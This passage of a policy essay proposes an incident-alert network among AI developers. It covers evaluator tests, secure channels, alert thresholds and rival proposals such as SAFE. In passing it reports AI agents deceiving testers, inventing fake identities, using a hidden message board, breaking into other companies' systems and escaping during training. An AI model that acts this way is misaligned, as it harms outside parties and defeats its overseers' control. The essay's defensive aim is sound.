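A neutral evaluator can test the finding without learning how the method works. The sender gives it access to two versions of the model, saved before and after the suspect stage of training. If only the later version deceives its testers, something in that stage is probably the cause. The evaluator then runs the same test on the rival's model and tells the rival the result.

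If the rival's model fails the test, the rival needs to know which training method to change. The agreement should then require the sender to name the method, with limits on how the rival can use that information, like those the FMF's members already accept. The sender would usually lose little, because a rival whose model has the same fault probably uses the same method. A rival whose model passes would learn only that some training method has a problem. But passing wouldn't prove that its model was safe, since a test that exposes one model's deception may not work on another.

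Recipients have an hour to acknowledge an alert and a day to answer it. If a duty officer doesn't respond, the hub calls the deputy and then a named executive. "Still checking" is an acceptable answer. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the cause were already known. The sender must correct or withdraw an alert that turns out to be wrong, and the hub sends the correction to everyone who received the original.

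The hub would tell CAISI and UK AISI if the danger extends to people outside the network, or if a member that seems exposed hasn't answered within a day. WHO has a similar power when a country refuses help with a serious outbreak. Members would agree to these conditions when they join, so that they don't have to argue during each crisis about whether to tell the government. The institutes would need their own staff on call at weekends to act on warnings. Companies would still file any legally required reports themselves.

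**Publication.** Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA's system after he misunderstood a garbled radio call and clipped restricted airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he proposes that AI reports stay confidential and their lessons become public. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers in publishing, but it wouldn't make the final decision on publication. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. Under this rule, the hub would eventually publish the Friday test and a description of the fault, so researchers outside the network could correct mistakes that its members had missed.

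### Secure channels and forged alerts

An intruder inside a developer's network may be reading its email, so the alert system has to work without the company's normal systems. Each duty officer could keep a separate phone and laptop for alerts, and a printed list of the other officers' numbers. Senders should submit the details through one channel and notify the recipient through another. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), for example, has partners submit reports through an encrypted web form and separately email a named representative.

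Forged alerts are a serious risk too. An attacker could delay a rival's model by reporting an invented flaw, or send "test code" that steals files. The forger might not even be human, since an agent in UK AISI's July test invented fake identities. Several precautions would help:

- Every alert carries a digital signature made with a key on a physical device, and officers exchange their keys in person.
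- Before taking any costly step, the recipient calls the sender back on the number in the printed list, never on one in the message.
- Both sides confirm a code word agreed in person, because software can imitate a colleague's voice.
- Recipients run any attached code on an isolated machine.

When an alert is about a company's own agents, staff also have to discuss it somewhere the agents can't read. After the discovery of the message board at OpenAI, nobody should assume an ordinary company chat is private enough.

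The hub would attract attackers because it would hold information about every member's unrepaired weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues recommend protecting such a system as a high-value asset. The hub could reduce the danger by storing only the one-page alerts and deleting them after each case closed. Members would keep the working jailbreaks themselves and encrypt them for particular recipients. If attackers took the hub offline, duty officers would use the printed list to call each other.

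Nobody will know whether any of this works until people practise it. Gekker and colleagues suggest exercises that simulate events such as a stolen model or a compromised training system, partly to discover who has the authority to shut things down. The hub should also run some drills without notice, including one with a forged alert.

### How sure should the sender be?

A sender that waits for certainty will often warn others too late, but members will stop paying attention to a network full of false alarms. How confident a sender should be before issuing a warning depends on how much harm a late warning would do compared with a false alarm.

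Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *F* the cost of responding to a false one. Sending the alert is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose missing a danger costs everyone combined $95 million more than dealing with it promptly, and a needless response costs recipients $5 million in staff and computing time. The threshold is then 5/(5 + 95), or 5%.

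Now suppose the members make 100 possible findings a year, of which 14% are real.

| Sender's confidence | Findings | Real | Harm avoided by sending ($ million) | Wasted on false alarms ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 950 | 50 | 900 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 285 | 135 | 150 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 95 | 245 | −150 |

The members should send the 50 findings in the top two rows. Of these, 37 are false alarms, so a network that is working well could be wrong almost three times out of four. Members would need to know this in advance, or they might decide after a few false alarms that the network was useless.

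The threshold also depends on what the sender asks for. If recipients only have to run a quick test, a needless response costs $1 million and the threshold falls to about 1%. If they have to pause a training run, it costs $50 million and the threshold rises to 34%. At 30% confidence, the Friday finding justifies asking for a test but not a pause.

Members could lose more than they gain by also sending the 50 weakest findings as requests for a quick test. These requests would avoid $95 million of harm and waste $49 million on false alarms, for a gain of $46 million. But if the extra messages led tired staff to overlook just one of the 13 real dangers in the other rows, the members would lose $95 million. The hub could instead collect weak findings in a weekly digest and forward one immediately only if a second developer reported something similar.

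This calculation counts everyone's losses, whereas a sender may think mainly of its own lost lead and legal risk. It also assumes that senders accurately estimate how likely their alerts are to be real. The hub could check this by comparing past estimates with what happened. If only 10% of a company's "50%" alerts turned out to be real, recipients could treat its next "50%" alert as about 10% likely to be real.

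### Where the published proposals disagree

The newest detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, blame-free analysis, and a neutral organisation that no single company or industry segment controls. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that anyone could reuse.

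Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects a problem. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would also report certain near misses and preserve records such as prompts and the agent's use of tools. Companies would have to report an incident even if the model had treated the real system as a simulation. This rule would address a past problem, since Anthropic at first played down its break-ins partly for that reason.

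SAFE's deadlines are too slow for urgent warnings between developers. Members would notify victims as soon as possible but would have four business days to send SAFE a first report. Members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under these rules, Anthropic's first report on the Mythos 5 attack it discovered on 24 July would have been due on 30 July, two days after UK AISI's test of the same model ended.

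The table compares SAFE with three other plans.

| | Members | Duty to share | Role of governments | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Developers, users of AI, cloud companies, researchers, infrastructure operators | Yes, for those that join | Observers without control | No stated bar |
| Gekker and colleagues | Developers, major users of AI and public bodies, under criteria still to be written | Possibly, in return for benefits | Partners in a two-way exchange | No stated position |
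| Banerjee and Aarne | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI; four cloud operators; four US security agencies | None described | Homeland Security sets it up | Not on the list |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members, then other frontier developers | None | Sharing still under discussion | No announced plans |

These plans differ most obviously in whom they leave out. Banerjee and Aarne include xAI, which the FMF's agreement does not cover, but no evaluators or independent researchers. SAFE is open to researchers, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance behind it. SAFE might therefore receive a lot of information from companies that use AI agents and little from the companies that train them.

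There is also disagreement over whether a new organisation is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, favours using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the White House's plan. That makes sense for warnings to banks and hospitals, which have such centres. But few analysts at those centres could judge whether a training method makes models deceptive, so developers still need a specialised hub, which could send the existing centres any alert that affected their members.

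A mix of mandatory and voluntary sharing looks best. Contracts should require members to acknowledge and answer alerts, and to report live attacks and faults in shared suppliers' systems. Google's silence about its break-ins suggests that companies won't always volunteer such news. Sharing findings about training methods could remain voluntary at first, because a company can easily hide them and a rule that nobody can check would mostly penalise honest members. Gekker and colleagues suggest tying membership benefits to reporting, so a company that never reported anything might lose access to the most detailed alerts.

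The hardest membership question is whether to admit Chinese developers. Banerjee and Aarne's plan is largely a defence against Chinese intelligence, so admitting Chinese companies would defeat its purpose. But those companies' models can go wrong in the same ways as American ones. A reader's comment on CircleID describes an agent at Alibaba that escaped during training. A cloud firewall caught it, and the team thought it was an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's records with the training logs. Alibaba mentioned the escape in a long technical paper, and the press took months to notice. American developers could have used that warning before their own agents escaped.

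Tiered access, which Gekker and colleagues also propose, would let the network include more developers without sharing everything with them. Any developer in the world that named a duty officer could send alerts about faults in training and testing, and could receive such alerts after a check for export controls. Only full members would receive jailbreaks, account details or information about intruders. The hub would have to ask the US government about this arrangement early, because members might leave if officials later objected.

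### Objections

Some members will probably leak, as the companies preparing the PHP repair did. A network can limit the damage by telling fewer people and by leaving the details of the attack out of most warnings, since most recipients need only a test and a description of the symptom. Members should also assume that secrecy will last days, not months, and agree on a public statement before anything leaks. If the test itself shows attackers what to do, leaving out the details doesn't help, so the alert should go only to developers that are probably exposed.

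Warnings can spread dangerous capabilities, because a company that hears about a rival's breakthrough may try to copy it. The evaluator's test prevents much of this, since a developer learns the name of a method only if its own model shows the fault. News that AI is accelerating AI research should still go to governments and evaluators first. Even so, competitors will learn from some alerts that a promising technique exists. Unless developers accept this occasionally, the network won't carry the most important findings.

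One fear is that the network will become a club of established developers. TNW's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports a similar fear about the regulation that the largest developers want, because they can afford to comply more easily than startups can. Accascina compares SAFE with the management of internet addresses. The US government began handing that work to a private organisation in 1998, but the organisation's international standing wasn't settled until 2016. He wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute lessons from the start, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

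The hub could also charge small developers little or nothing, publish its admission criteria, and send appeals to someone outside the organisation, an option GISAID's critics never had. It shouldn't certify models or decide who may sell them, because that power would make it much more useful to a company that wanted to keep competitors out of the market.

Companies may well try to use the network to avoid regulation, and a voluntary network can't discover what its members hide. The same reader on CircleID points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot, while the public learned of most AI break-ins only when developers chose to disclose them. Embedded evaluators and legal reporting duties would still be necessary. The hub could make membership harder to use as an excuse by including missed deadlines in a yearly report like the one suggested for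 the FMF.

### What could start now

| Time needed | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Weeks | Duty officers and deputies; the printed contact list; the form; digital keys; standing authority to send; a first drill |
| Months | New members; fees and a governing board; contracts that let evaluators test a finding at several developers; export licences for named safety staff |
| Legislation | Protection from private antitrust suits; limits on regulators' use of alerts; protection for employees who contact the hub |

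Proposals differ on how much sharing must wait for legal changes. Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing antitrust protections may not cover sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, so the Department of Homeland Security must create a safe harbor. Only Congress could add protection from private lawsuits, for example by passing the information-sharing half of the July bill. SAFE has no safe harbor. Its backers expect the security industry's habit of sharing to be enough, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But companies that mainly sell chips or security software have less to disclose about their own failures than companies whose models broke into other people's systems.

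Everything in the table's first row would fit within the FMF members' existing agreement, so they don't need to wait for this argument to end. They could begin by calling every member's duty officer at 5 p.m. on a Friday and publishing how many answered within an hour.
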